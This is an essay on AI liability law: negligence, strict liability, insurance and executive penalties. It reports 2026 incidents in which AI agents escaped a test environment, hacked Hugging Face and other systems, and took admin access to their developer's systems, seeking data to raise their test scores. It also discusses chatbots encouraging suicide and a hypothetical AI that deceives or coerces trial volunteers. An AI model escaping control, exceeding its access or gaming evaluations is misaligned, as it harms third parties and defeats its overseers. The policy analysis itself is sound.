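Ramakrishnan proposes a rule that would improve that chance. Normally a plaintiff has to show what the developer did wrong. Under his rule, she could take her case to a jury by showing that the model had clearly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a user to kill himself or by confirming the delusions of someone who was obviously psychotic. The jury could then find the developer careless without evidence of what happened inside the company, but it would not have to. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had been careful.

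Courts already apply similar rules to accidents that usually happen only when someone has been careless. AI models behave in many strange ways, so judges would need a test for what counts as a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests asking whether the behaviour would have been a serious crime or intentional tort if a person had done it, or whether it violated a clear expectation of safety.

One of his reasons is that plaintiffs may struggle to find expert witnesses. Many people who understand frontier models have worked for the developers and may still own shares in them. Independent organisations that test the models rely on the developers for access and have reason not to antagonise them. The rule would let a family bring a strong case without persuading one of these experts to testify.

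The rule would also make a developer's records more useful to it. If the model's behaviour is enough to get a case to a jury, the company needs evidence that it took care, and it can't present test results if it never ran the tests. But the rule concerns only carelessness, so the plaintiff would still have to prove that the model's behaviour caused the harm, which may be the hardest part of a suicide case.

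The rule might also reduce what the public learns, if Jacob and Shapira are right that the need to prove fault makes plaintiffs investigate. A family that could win with a chat log would have less reason to find out who shortened the safety tests. Ramakrishnan replies that it is arguably wrong to make an injured person bear extra cost and uncertainty to inform everyone else. He also expects plaintiffs to keep investigating, because when a company has behaved badly, juries award more for pain and suffering and can add punitive damages. As evidence, he cites the allegations about Altman in several complaints, including the one in Raine.

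Those complaints are weaker evidence than he suggests, because the plaintiffs filed them under present law and could not count on winning without proof of carelessness. With a malfunction rule, a developer might also settle before its executives had to testify. California's rule on punitive damages would still give lawyers a reason to investigate senior people, at least in cases that did not settle early.

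## AI agents' break-ins and harms too large for a developer to pay

In 2026, AI agents working for the companies that developed them broke into other organisations' computers. An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by itself instead of only answering questions. These organisations had not chosen to use the agents, whereas most of the families suing over chatbots lost someone who had chosen to use one. The known break-ins seem to have done little lasting damage. But a more capable agent, or a criminal with a powerful model, might do more harm than any developer could pay for, and the threat of damages deters a company less when it cannot pay them in full.

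### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when its agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part, looking for data that would raise their test scores, according to a legal complaint described in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

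The agents were active inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. Hugging Face said they had opened five customer datasets, which seemed to relate to hacking tests, and that it had found no effect on other customers' material, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. It later emerged that OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems, a library of shared software, in May and entered Australian government websites in June. Anthropic and Google disclosed unauthorised access by their own models, as Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports.

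Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to deal with the breach and had taken no legal action when others began to sue, according to Punto Informatico's *Attacco contro Hugging Face*. A suit would also have raised a difficult question under California's anti-hacking law, which lets a computer's owner sue for losses caused by people who knowingly gain access without permission. Courts have yet to settle whose knowledge counts when an AI agent gains that access.

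A negligence claim might fail because nothing was damaged. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that keeps entering a company's database. It destroys no data, but the company spends a lot of money investigating and protecting itself. Tort law does not currently compensate for this, so he suggests that courts borrow from computer crime law to create a new duty of care. Product liability would not help either, because it covers only products that a company has sold or distributed, and OpenAI was still testing its models. Negligence applies to a company's internal testing as well as to its products, which Ramakrishnan considers a major advantage.

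### Suits that do not ask for damages

No award or settlement over the break-ins had become public by mid-November 2026, and the main suits do not seek compensation for the victims. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI on 29 September, seeking a court order to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. The agents had not attacked LASST, but it argues that it may sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the incident. It also cites a California law that bars companies from using the defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI says the case is "completely without merit".

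California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, claiming that it misled the public about its safeguards and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning an activity that harms or endangers a whole community. He wants a judge to make the company remove the danger and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

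Bonta also seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each of the two named defendants for every violation he proves. The total depends mostly on what the court counts as a violation. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though not all of these were break-ins. If the court counted 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face traced to the agents, they would total $88m.

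California has named only OpenAI's foundation and the company as defendants. It can add others later, but for now Sam Altman faces less personal risk from this suit than from the Raine family's, in which they accuse him of overruling his safety staff.

Federal investigators may reach him sooner. The FTC, which began investigating AI companies over the summer, sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas on 14 October for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It also plans to seek testimony from both companies' top executives, according to an unnamed source in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The FTC had announced no charges or penalties by mid-November.

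The eight states that sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in October also complain about its "cyberhacking agents" (Associated Press, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). On 18 November Arizona's attorney general announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other companies over agents that had apparently got into banks, which she did not name (Thomas, *Arizona investigating OpenAI, other firms over possible rogue agents*). The investigation may not lead to charges.

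### Why developers paused

Developers had already made several changes before LASST sued. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in training models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also said it was isolating its tests better, restricting its agents' internet access and monitoring them more closely. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In late September OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over security concerns, according to Mint's *OpenAI sued after 700-agent AI swarm hacked Hugging Face*.

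The prospect of paying Hugging Face damages explains little of this. Hugging Face's losses seem to have been modest, it was cooperating with OpenAI, and delaying a flagship model probably costs far more than such a claim would. OpenAI's lawyers may have worried more about the next incident, because a company that has lost control of its agents once would struggle to convince a jury that it could not have foreseen a second escape.

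Government pressure is a better explanation. The FTC was already investigating, and more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about the attack, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. When Altman slowed OpenAI's work in September, he said the world deserved confidence that American AI companies would act responsibly. He seemed to be answering politicians and the public, though a chief executive probably wouldn't mention fear of lawsuits even if he felt it.

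OpenAI's staff may also have mattered. California's complaint quotes current and former employees who warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Customers had a selfish reason to care too, because an agent that escapes from its developer's test might also ignore their instructions. In the pollution studies, by contrast, companies that hurt strangers usually lost little business. Thomas reports that large US banks have been stopping outside AI agents from operating in customers' accounts, though the banks may have other reasons.

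The developers were also protecting themselves. According to California, OpenAI's agents compromised the company's own systems and gained administrator access to critical ones. A factory owner can avoid his own pollution by living upstream, but OpenAI cannot so easily avoid harm from an agent it has lost control of. Even without the threat of a lawsuit, the company had a strong reason to stop and improve its controls.

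Each of these motives was a reason to pause, so the pauses cannot show how much each one mattered. Anthropic is not a useful comparison, because it had its own incidents and the FTC was investigating it too.

Even after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent allegedly escaped during training on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. California says OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but let the training run continue for another two hours.

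The suits also give developers reasons both to disclose incidents and to hide them. LASST's complaint quotes OpenAI's account of the test, so publishing that account helped a plaintiff. But a developer that hides incidents to avoid being sued can expect other plaintiffs to cite its secrecy. California accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation, and notes that the company had made public only 27 of its 80 or more losses of control. In September OpenAI promised to disclose such incidents even when it was unsure they were important.

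### When a company cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages it owes. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5bn in assets whose model might cause a $200bn catastrophe. The developer can choose among three safety programmes. The table shows expected liability, assuming that the developer is strictly liable and loses everything it owns if the catastrophe happens.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Company's expected liability | Expected harm |
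|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100m | $4bn |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $50m | $2bn |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $25m | $1bn |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $5m | $200m |

The comprehensive programme is easily the best for society, but the basic one is best for the company, costing it $60m in total, including expected liability. Moving from the basic to the advanced programme would cost $40m and prevent $1bn of expected harm, but reduce the company's expected liability by only $25m. Larger damages would change nothing, because the company already loses all it has.

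Ramakrishnan thinks negligence works better than strict liability here. Under strict liability, extra care helps the company only by making the catastrophe less likely. Under negligence, extra care also improves the company's chance of persuading a jury that it behaved reasonably. If it succeeds, it keeps its $5bn. If a jury would always find the basic programme careless, the company would prefer the advanced programme when that gave it a better than 60% chance of winning in court after a catastrophe.

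He says a negligence rule would also give the company a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme. On his figures, that incentive would be too small, because the programme costs $200m and a company with no safety programme expects to lose only $100m. A developer that cared only about money would reject the programme under either rule.

The largest developers are also worth far more than $5bn. A company as big as Meta, worth more than $1 trillion, could pay for a $200bn catastrophe, though its shareholders would be furious. But Ramakrishnan also describes a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in one of two ways. One carries a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Either disaster would bankrupt the developer under strict liability, so it has no financial reason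 to choose the safer release.

The choice of rule may also affect who wins arguments inside the company. Under negligence, the general counsel can tell the chief executive that following the industry's best practice would help protect the company from ruin. Under strict liability, the general counsel has a weaker argument, because a court would ignore how careful the company had been. Ramakrishnan expects more decisions to fall to programmers and businesspeople, who may worry less about such risks.

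### Gambling to stay in business

A developer that has already caused a disaster may have a reason to take more risks. Suppose it has $5bn in assets and expects to owe $20bn once a lawsuit ends. Its shareholders will get nothing if it behaves cautiously. But it could rush out a new model with a 10% chance of earning $30bn and a 90% chance of doing another $10bn of harm. If the gamble succeeds, the company pays its debt and has $15bn left. On average, the gamble gains shareholders $1.5bn and loses society $6bn.

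Ramakrishnan calls this a gamble for resurrection and thinks the danger is especially serious because developers are already racing to build AI that far surpasses humans. A government rescue would not entirely remove the temptation, because executives would still expect to lose money, status and power themselves if the company became insolvent. Negligence liability might restrain them a little, since they could still win the first case and reckless behaviour in the meantime would look bad to the jury.

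### Weil's case for strict liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability in *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms* (2026). His main concern is that AI models can develop dangerous behaviour that nobody yet knows how to predict or prevent. If no available precaution would have stopped it, a plaintiff cannot point to one that the developer should have taken. A court applying negligence law would then ask whether the developer had tested its model carefully, even though the mistake may have been to build the model at all.

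Causation is also difficult to prove. A plaintiff who shows that the developer skipped a safety test it should have run would still have to show that the test would have prevented her injury. That is hard when even the developer cannot fully explain why its model behaved as it did. Under strict liability, she would need to prove only that the model caused the injury.

Ramakrishnan replies that a court can treat the release of an unpredictable model as careless in itself. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court similarly held in 2014 that a company could be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. He adds that courts often relax the rules on causation when a defendant has clearly been careless and the injury is the kind that care would have prevented.

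He also worries that strict liability would discourage useful releases. A model that finds security flaws can help criminals break into computers, but it can help many more people fix the flaws in their own. The developer would pay for the break-ins without receiving most of the benefit of the fixes. Under negligence, a jury can weigh those benefits. Weil's rule would therefore be most attractive for models that mainly benefit the developer and its paying customers, because the price those customers pay can cover the damages.

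American courts seem unlikely to adopt strict liability soon. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that current law is unlikely to support it if judges consider AI socially useful. He thinks negligence liability can still push developers towards better testing, as he believes it has in computer security.

### Charging for the catastrophe in advance

Ramakrishnan's figures show that strict liability alone does not solve the judgment-proof problem. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages when a model causes a smaller injury in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for the larger risk while it still had money. In one of Weil's examples, an AI system running a drug trial cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining. The injured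 participants can be compensated, but the system's behaviour suggests that it might do something far worse in another setting.

Ramakrishnan's developer shows how large such an award might have to be. With the basic safety programme, there is a 1% chance of $200bn of harm, of which the company could pay only $5bn. The expected shortfall is 1% of $195bn, or $1.95bn. If the same flaw also had a 50% chance of causing a smaller accident that ended in a lawsuit, punitive damages of $3.9bn in that lawsuit would make up the shortfall. If the advanced programme halved the chance of both events, adopting it would reduce the company's expected liability by $1bn, exactly as much as it would save society, so the company would spend the extra $40m on it.

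The scheme depends on smaller accidents happening often enough. If the chance of one were 10% instead of 50%, the award would have to be $19.5bn, nearly four times what the company owns, so the company would be judgment-proof again. In this example, the scheme works in full only if the chance of a smaller accident is at least 39%. Weil accepts that punitive damages may not be enough where smaller accidents are rare. He proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models.

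After paying an award, a company might also train its model to stop deceiving trial volunteers without making it any less likely to deceive people elsewhere. Weil would reduce this problem by making the award larger when the precautions that would have prevented the injury would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. That is sensible in theory, but a jury would have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, using evidence from experts who disagree. Developers could not easily predict the award, so it would give them little guidance on which precautions to take.

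Courts would have to change their approach to punitive damages considerably. They usually require malice or recklessness, whereas Weil would require neither. The US Supreme Court also said in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation would seldom be constitutional. If the smaller accident caused $50m of harm, an award of $3.9bn would be 78 times the compensation. Weil hopes legislatures will act if judges do not, but a state law cannot override the Constitution. His best argument is that the Supreme Court has sometimes considered the harm a defendant's conduct could have caused, as well as the harm it did cause.

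The Hugging Face attack looks like the kind of warning Weil has in mind, because it did modest damage but showed that OpenAI could lose control of hundreds of agents. Yet Hugging Face did not sue. It might have done so for the chance of a multibillion-dollar award, but companies in the same industry often have reasons to stay on good terms.

### Would insurers make AI safer?

Rune Kvist and colleagues argue in *Underwriting Superintelligence* (2025) that insurers could do much to make AI safe by setting standards and testing products. Fire insurers did this for buildings, and American car insurers crash-test cars and publish the results. Kvist co-founded a company that sells insurance for AI agents, so he would profit if the idea caught on.

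Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, are more sceptical. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* they draw on the history of cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches. Cyber insurance resembles AI insurance more closely than fire insurance does. Fire insurers can learn from old claims because buildings burn in much the same way from one decade to the next, but hackers change their methods, so last year's claims may be little help in predicting next year's.

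For years, cyber insurers competed mainly on price and asked customers to do little more than fill in a questionnaire. Losses from ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, rose sharply around 2020. Insurers then raised their prices and began to require basic precautions, such as a second step when staff log in. So insurers can improve their customers' behaviour, but in this case they acted after years of claims and required measures that security experts already recommended. Nobody has a comparable list of proven precautions for controlling advanced AI.

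Insurance may even have made it harder to learn from attacks. Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people in the field for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that after a breach, insurers often send the victim to a lawyer, who hires the technical investigators. To keep the findings out of court, lawyers may tell the investigators not to write a report or recommend improvements. An AI developer that handled its incidents this way would protect itself from plaintiffs, but its engineers would learn less from those incidents.

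Calo's more hopeful view of computer security fits this history, since the threat of negligence suits could improve security even if insurers add little. But the threat of suits and insurance have both worked slowly, and break-ins remain common.

Insurers also cannot cover the largest harms. The reinsurer Munich Re estimated worldwide cyber insurance premiums at about $15bn in 2024, so a single $200bn catastrophe would consume more than 13 years of premiums. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300m for new AI risks, although one of its sources put the figure much lower. Some large American insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Requiring developers to carry tens of billions of dollars of insurance might therefore amount to a ban. Insurers influence small-town police departments by stopping the careless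 ones, but a ban would stop careful AI developers as well as careless ones.

### Making developers pay for one another

Other developers may have the money and expertise that insurers lack. Under shared residual liability, a developer that causes a catastrophe pays until its money runs out, and its rivals pay the rest. If a company with $5bn caused $25bn of harm, four rivals splitting the remaining $20bn equally would each owe $5bn. Facing that risk, they would have a strong reason to find out how the company tests its models and to press it to improve.

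The American nuclear industry has operated under a version of this rule for decades. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the owner of a reactor must buy about $500m of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owner of each reactor contributes up to roughly $158m per reactor, which creates a pool of about $16bn. If damages exceeded the pool, victims would depend on Congress to provide more money.

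The nuclear industry also polices itself. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, its companies founded an institute that inspects and rates each plant, and the chief executives hear one another's ratings in private. This puts pressure on the person in charge in a way that damages seldom do. The companies founded the institute when the accident made them fear that the government would shut their plants. They had already shared the cost of accidents before then, so shared liability was probably not the main cause.

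AI developers would be harder to organise than electricity companies because they compete more fiercely and guard their methods closely. Competition law limits what rivals may agree, and established developers could use safety as an excuse to keep newcomers out. Under the rule, the reckless developer still could not lose more than its $5bn, whoever paid the rest. It would become more careful only if its rivals could inspect its work and punish it, but they might prefer to keep one another's accidents quiet.

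### Bills to shield developers, and bills to expose them

Illinois Senate Bill 3444 would protect the developer of a frontier model from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1bn of property damage. To qualify, the developer must have published reports on its safety practices and must not have caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. Wired reported in April 2026, when the bill was before the state's Senate, that OpenAI supported it and Anthropic opposed it.

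Liability still gives developers some reason to invest in safety, although supporters of a shield can fairly say that it deters such disasters poorly because no company could pay for them. In Ramakrishnan's example, the developer has reason to spend $10m on the basic safety programme because doing so halves its expected liability from $100m to $50m. A shield would remove that reason, and publishing a report could cost much less than the programme. The exception for recklessness would keep some pressure on executives, since plaintiffs could still try to prove what the executives knew.

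The policy analyst Dean Ball asks for more in return in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under his proposal, the government would license private bodies to set safety standards and check that developers follow them. A developer could choose to join, and if it met the standards, people harmed by someone else's misuse of its models could not sue it in tort. A body that neglected its duties could lose its licence, and its developers would then lose their protection. Developers might shop for the most lenient body, as they might for an undemanding insurer. A California bill with a similar plan, SB 813, did not pass in 2025.

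The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, has instead drafted model bills that would hold developers liable. A model bill is a text for legislators to copy and has no legal force until a legislature passes it.

A 2025 Rhode Island bill resembling Weil's proposal would have made developers strictly liable when a model injured someone who was not using it, if a person who behaved the same way would have committed a tort. It did not become law. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, but Congress has not passed it. The act would treat AI systems as products, which would settle the question OpenAI is now contesting in court.

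The European Union has gone further with a new product liability directive, which takes effect in December 2026 and makes it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective software, including AI. Only injured individuals can claim under it, so it would not have helped a company in Hugging Face's position.

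## Bank managers, and proposals to make AI executives pay personally

Most AI lawsuits and bills target companies. Some reformers also want executives to lose their own money, or want prosecutors to bring charges. Banking offers the best evidence on these ideas, because governments have repeatedly changed how much bank managers stand to lose.

### New England bankers and their wives' property

In the 1860s, shareholders in US national banks had double liability. If the bank failed, they lost their shares and could also owe its creditors up to the shares' face value. The law required directors to own shares, so the people running a bank risked some of their own wealth. Often their wives' wealth was at risk too, because much of what a woman owned became her husband's when they married, and his creditors could take it.

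Starting in the 1840s, however, New England states passed laws that protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for new marriages. Suppose two bankers each own shares with a face value of $10,000 and $2,000 of other property, and each has a wife with $20,000 in bonds. If their banks fail with large debts, both lose their shares and owe another $10,000. Creditors can collect all of it from the banker who married before the law, because they can take his wife's bonds, but only $2,000 from the one who married after it.

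*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) used this difference to study banks between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers had married after the law changed borrowed more relative to their capital, took longer to admit losses and made more loans that were risky or fraudulent. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The study found no evidence that limiting liability increased investment in the surrounding area, so the extra risk does not seem to have brought much public benefit.

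Managers who married later were probably younger, and younger men may take more risks, but age alone would not explain why the effects were largest among the managers whose liability had fallen most. The result is harder to apply to a modern company. These bankers had no directors' insurance, and they owed the money whether or not they had been careless. They also risked their depositors' savings, not the safety of strangers. The study shows that managers take fewer risks when their own households would pay, but it does not show that a modern law can make them pay.

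### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators struggled to punish senior bankers because responsibility for most decisions was unclear. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in March 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. A senior manager needs the regulators' approval, and her firm must give them a list of her responsibilities. The regulators can fine or ban her if the firm breaks a rule in her area and they prove that she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The law as first passed required her to prove that she had taken such steps, but Parliament changed this in 2016.

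The regulators' rules forbid firms from paying these fines for their managers or insuring managers against them, although insurance may cover legal costs. The rules therefore prevent the kind of arrangement in which cities pay on behalf of police officers and insurers pay on behalf of directors.

The list of responsibilities addresses the problem at General Motors, where Anton Valukas could not identify who had made the decisions about the ignition switch. It may also improve record-keeping. GM's staff learned to avoid the word "defect", but a manager who might have to show that she took reasonable steps has a reason to write them down.

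Fines against senior managers have been rare, and the best-known ones were modest. In 2018 the regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying in 2016 to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising a colleague. The fine was about 15% of his 2016 pay.

A case at TSB, another British bank, is closer to the decisions that worry AI reformers. In April 2018 the bank moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, which failed and locked many of them out. The regulators fined TSB £48.65m in 2022. In 2023, five years after the failure, they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for accepting, without proper checks, a supplier's assurance that it was ready. His fine was less than 0.2% of the bank's.

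In a 2020 evaluation by the Bank of England's regulatory arm, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. But they were answering their own regulator, and the evaluation did not compare their conduct with that of similar firms outside the regime. Banks also faced stricter rules on capital and bonuses in the same years. In 2025 the government proposed to halve the regime's burden on firms, which had complained about slow approvals, among other things.

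### What two Wells Fargo executives lost

Staff at Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for, because they could not otherwise meet their sales targets. Over about five years the bank dismissed some 5,300 people for this, most of them fairly junior. In September 2016 it agreed to pay $185m to regulators and the city of Los Angeles. The public then became angry with the chief executive, John Stumpf, and with Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the retail bank.

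| | Stumpf | Tolstedt |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the board cancelled or took back | $69m | $66m |
| Bank regulator's penalty | $17.5m | $17m |
| Payment to the SEC | $2.5m | $4.9m |
| Criminal fine | None | $100,000 |
| Total | $89m | $88m |

Tolstedt also pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation. Federal rules stop banks from reimbursing or insuring executives for regulators' penalties, so the executives bore these losses themselves. In a derivative suit over the same scandal, by contrast, insurers paid the whole $240m settlement.

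Most of the money came from cancelled pay. The bank had already paid Stumpf $28m of the total, but the rest was shares and options that neither executive could yet sell or use. A board can cancel an award much more easily than it can recover money an executive has already received.

Even losses of this size did not cause the main reform, since Wells Fargo announced the end of its sales targets within days of the $185m settlement, before either executive had lost anything. The penalties may have frightened managers at other banks, but nobody has measured that. Tolstedt settled with the regulators in 2023, seven years after she left, and a penalty that comes so late is a distant threat to a manager with a sales target to meet this quarter.

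### When a personal penalty adds something

If a company can pay for all the harm it causes and can punish its staff as severely as necessary, suing the company should be enough. Polinsky and Shavell were writing after disasters such as the chemical leak at Bhopal in India, in which neither condition held. Such cases led to an argument for fining employees directly, which Logue, Thomas and Zhang (2026) explain in *Sanctioning Negligent Bankers*. A fine from the state can deter an employee even if the company cannot pay the damages it owes. It also adds to the threat of dismissal and can be imposed after she has left the company.

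Suppose a manager can lower the chance of a serious accident from 6% to 1% by delaying a project, but would lose a $100,000 bonus. If an accident happened, she would be dismissed, which would cost her $1m. Delaying reduces her expected loss by $50,000, which is less than the bonus, so she goes ahead. If she also had to pay a $1.5m fine after an accident, delaying would reduce her expected loss by $125,000, so she would delay.

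The fine would still deter the manager if her employer raised her salary to make up for the risk, though critics sometimes treat such a raise as a way of undoing the penalty. A manager who delays has a 1% chance of a $1.5m fine, so the raise needs to be only about $15,000, and she receives it whatever she decides. The fine would lose its effect only if the company indemnified her by promising to repay her after an accident.

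Polinsky and Shavell would imprison employees who did not pay their fines. Logue and colleagues object that this would amount to a debtors' prison.

### Five years' pay for a negligent banker

Logue and colleagues think personal penalties matter even more for banks than for chemical companies. The government insures deposits, so depositors have little reason to watch what a bank does with their money. Fining a bank that has already failed doesn't give it a reason to be careful. Silicon Valley Bank's collapse in 2023 cost the government's deposit insurance fund around $19bn.

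Their proposal would make an executive pay up to five years of her total compensation if her negligence substantially increased the risk of her bank's failure. Gross negligence or a crime could triple the penalty. A government rescue prompted by the bank's own troubles would count as a failure, but ordinary emergency loans from the Federal Reserve would not. Insurers could not cover the penalty.

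The chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank earned about $10m in 2022, so his baseline penalty would have been around $50m, or 1/380 of the fund's loss. Logue and colleagues prefer negligence to strict liability because no banker could pay for the harm in full. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence for much the same reason when an AI developer might go bankrupt.

The executive in the earlier example could skip a $20m safety test and collect a $1m bonus. The test lowered the chance of a damages award from 5% to 2%, so a penalty that followed every award had to be about $32m to change her mind. Under a negligence rule, she owes nothing if she ran the test, so testing cuts her own risk from 5% to zero and a $19m penalty is enough. If her total pay is $4m a year, a penalty of five years' pay would be $20m, just above that threshold. But if regulators could prove negligence only half the time, she would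 skip the test unless they could treble the penalty.

Regulators may not use a power to make executives pay. The government can already sue directors and officers of failed banks for gross negligence, but Logue and colleagues say it has not used this power in a way that would deter others. In 2010 Congress told regulators to restrict pay that encourages excessive risk, and 15 years later they had not issued the rule. Logue and colleagues want a bank's failure to automatically start the process against its executives, which would give officials less room to excuse them. Under Colorado's police law, by contrast, the officer's own employer decides whether he must pay.

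### Caution, recruitment and blame

An executive who faces a large personal penalty may spend her company's money to protect herself. Jennifer Arlen fears that negligence liability would lead managers to avoid useful risks or spend too much on compliance. She would put the duty mainly on directors, who have less to gain from misconduct than officers do. She would require directors to seek out information about wrongdoing, but would penalise only bad faith. Logue and colleagues reply that officers make the dangerous decisions. They would penalise failures that any competent banker would recognise, such as removing protection against rising interest rates while rates are rising, or repeatedly ignoring the bank's own risk managers.

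They accept that qualified people might refuse the job if bad luck could cost them years of pay, and this is another reason they reject strict liability. Negligence reduces this problem but does not remove it, because regulators judge a manager's decisions already knowing that the bank failed. The New England study is somewhat reassuring, since protecting bankers from liability did not visibly increase local investment. But those bankers may have had few better jobs to go to, unlike an AI executive whom rivals would like to hire.

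Large decisions also involve many people. Suppose four executives each make a careless decision that adds two percentage points to the chance that a bank fails. If it does fail, nobody can prove that any one decision caused the failure, so all four might escape liability under the usual rules on causation. Logue and colleagues would hold each of them liable for substantially increasing the risk. In 2011, US regulators issued rules that go further for failed financial companies outside banking. The government can recover two years' pay from senior executives unless they disprove negligence, even if nothing they did caused the failure.

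A looser rule on causation makes it easier to penalise everyone responsible, but also to pick a convenient culprit. TSB's chief information officer paid a fine, but its chief executive did not. The written list of responsibilities made that choice less arbitrary, but such a list may also encourage a chief executive to assign the most dangerous responsibilities to someone else.

### Liability for AI executives who skip outside checks

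Ramakrishnan suggests making a developer's officers and directors personally liable after a catastrophe if they had failed to employ independent evaluators or to use a precaution that a comparable developer used. Delaware law would ordinarily let the company cover those who had acted in good faith and buy insurance for the rest. A catastrophe that bankrupted the company would leave it unable to cover them, but the insurance could still pay out, so a legislature that wanted officers and directors to pay personally would have to ban the insurance too.

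The two conditions are more definite than a general duty of care, which should limit excessive caution. An executive can check before a launch whether she has hired evaluators. Prosecutors or plaintiffs would not have to establish whose idea it was to go without evaluators, because every officer and director would know of the duty. The rule would also penalize deliberate ignorance of a danger, which is Ramakrishnan's main worry about ordinary liability.

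The comparison with other developers is less reliable. If none of them uses an expensive precaution, nobody is liable for leaving it out, so a few companies could keep the standard low by doing equally little. They would also have less reason to publish their methods. But a developer that did adopt a precaution could force its rivals to pay for it too.

Whether the threat of a personal penalty works depends on how much of the company the executive owns. In Ramakrishnan's example of a $5bn developer, the best safety programme costs the company $145m more than the basic one, after allowing for the damages it might owe. An executive with 0.5% of the shares bears $725,000 of that. The basic programme leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe, so she would choose the better one only if she stood to lose more than $72.5m personally if one happened. If she held 0.1% of the shares, that threshold would fall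 to $14.5m. Personal penalties therefore work best on salaried executives with few shares, because other shareholders would bear most of the cost of safety, while large shareholders are the people most deterred by company damages. For the same reason, salaried executives are the most likely to spend too much on safety when threatened with personal penalties.

### Criminal charges for AI companies

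In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Slabe (2026) proposes a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI system. Prosecutors would have to prove that the system caused harm above some threshold and that the company had developed and deployed it, including for internal use. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions. He takes the structure from a 2023 British law, under which a large organisation is guilty if someone acting for it commits fraud for its benefit and it had no reasonable procedures to prevent the fraud.

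Existing criminal law mostly requires a guilty human. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they did things that would have been crimes if a person had done them, but an AI system cannot have a guilty mind in law. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis proposes treating a company's AI like an employee, so that its acts count as the company's own. Slabe objects that a company would then be guilty whatever precautions it had taken.

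The company would pay any fine, and insurers seldom cover criminal fines, so shareholders would bear the loss and executives would keep their money. Slabe expects a conviction to threaten executives' careers, and a court could also withdraw a model or supervise the company's reforms. At General Motors, however, prosecutors charged only the company, and the chief executive kept her job. Slabe admits that offences of this kind rarely produce convictions. His proposal answers some of the other objections well, since prosecutors would not need a scapegoat, and a developer with good test records would have less to fear than one that had avoided testing.

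Slabe wants a criminal court to decide whether the precautions against incidents like the Hugging Face attack were reasonable. But that attack seems to have done little lasting damage, so a harm threshold high enough to exclude trivial cases might exclude it too.

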